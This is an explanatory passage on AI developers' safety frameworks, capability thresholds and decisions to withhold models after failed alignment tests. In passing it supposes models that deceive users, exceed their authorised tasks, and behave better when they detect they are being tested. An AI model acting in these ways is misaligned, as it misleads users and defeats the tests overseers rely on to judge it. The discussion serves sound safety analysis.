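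Sixteen AI developers made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published their own frameworks. These mostly use "if-then" rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability, the company must apply particular protections before going further. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and requires safeguards once a model's capabilities reach a "High" level. Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that the thresholds in such frameworks were still largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons.

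Murray and colleagues object that these rules measure what a model can do, not how much harm is likely, so nobody can tell whether the protections are sufficient. They are right that a capability is not a risk. But a company can quickly test for a capability threshold with automated benchmarks, whereas experts can need up to a month of part-time work to produce the estimates for a single risk model. The threshold can also trigger protections against attacks that no analyst has listed, provided that the attacks depend on the tested capability.

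### Holding a model back after failed tests

A developer also does not need a risk estimate to decide against releasing a model. For example, its standards may prohibit a model from deceiving users or going beyond its authorised tasks. If a new model does both in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the developer can withhold it for breaking those standards.

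The developer can withhold the model without listing possible accidents or estimating how much harm they would do. In that respect, the standard resembles the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The developer also decides before release, so the decision does not depend on monitoring afterwards.

A standard like this works well for rejecting a model that behaves badly in tests, but it is less clear what passing would prove. Jackson and colleagues note concerns that models may detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves better under test could pass without being safe. Even an accurate test gives only a rate of bad behaviour. If a model exceeded its permissions in one test out of 10,000, and the tests resembled real use, it would do so about 1,000 times a day when customers gave it ten million daily tasks. The developer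 would have to estimate separately how many of those cases would hurt anyone, which depends on what customers had given the model access to.
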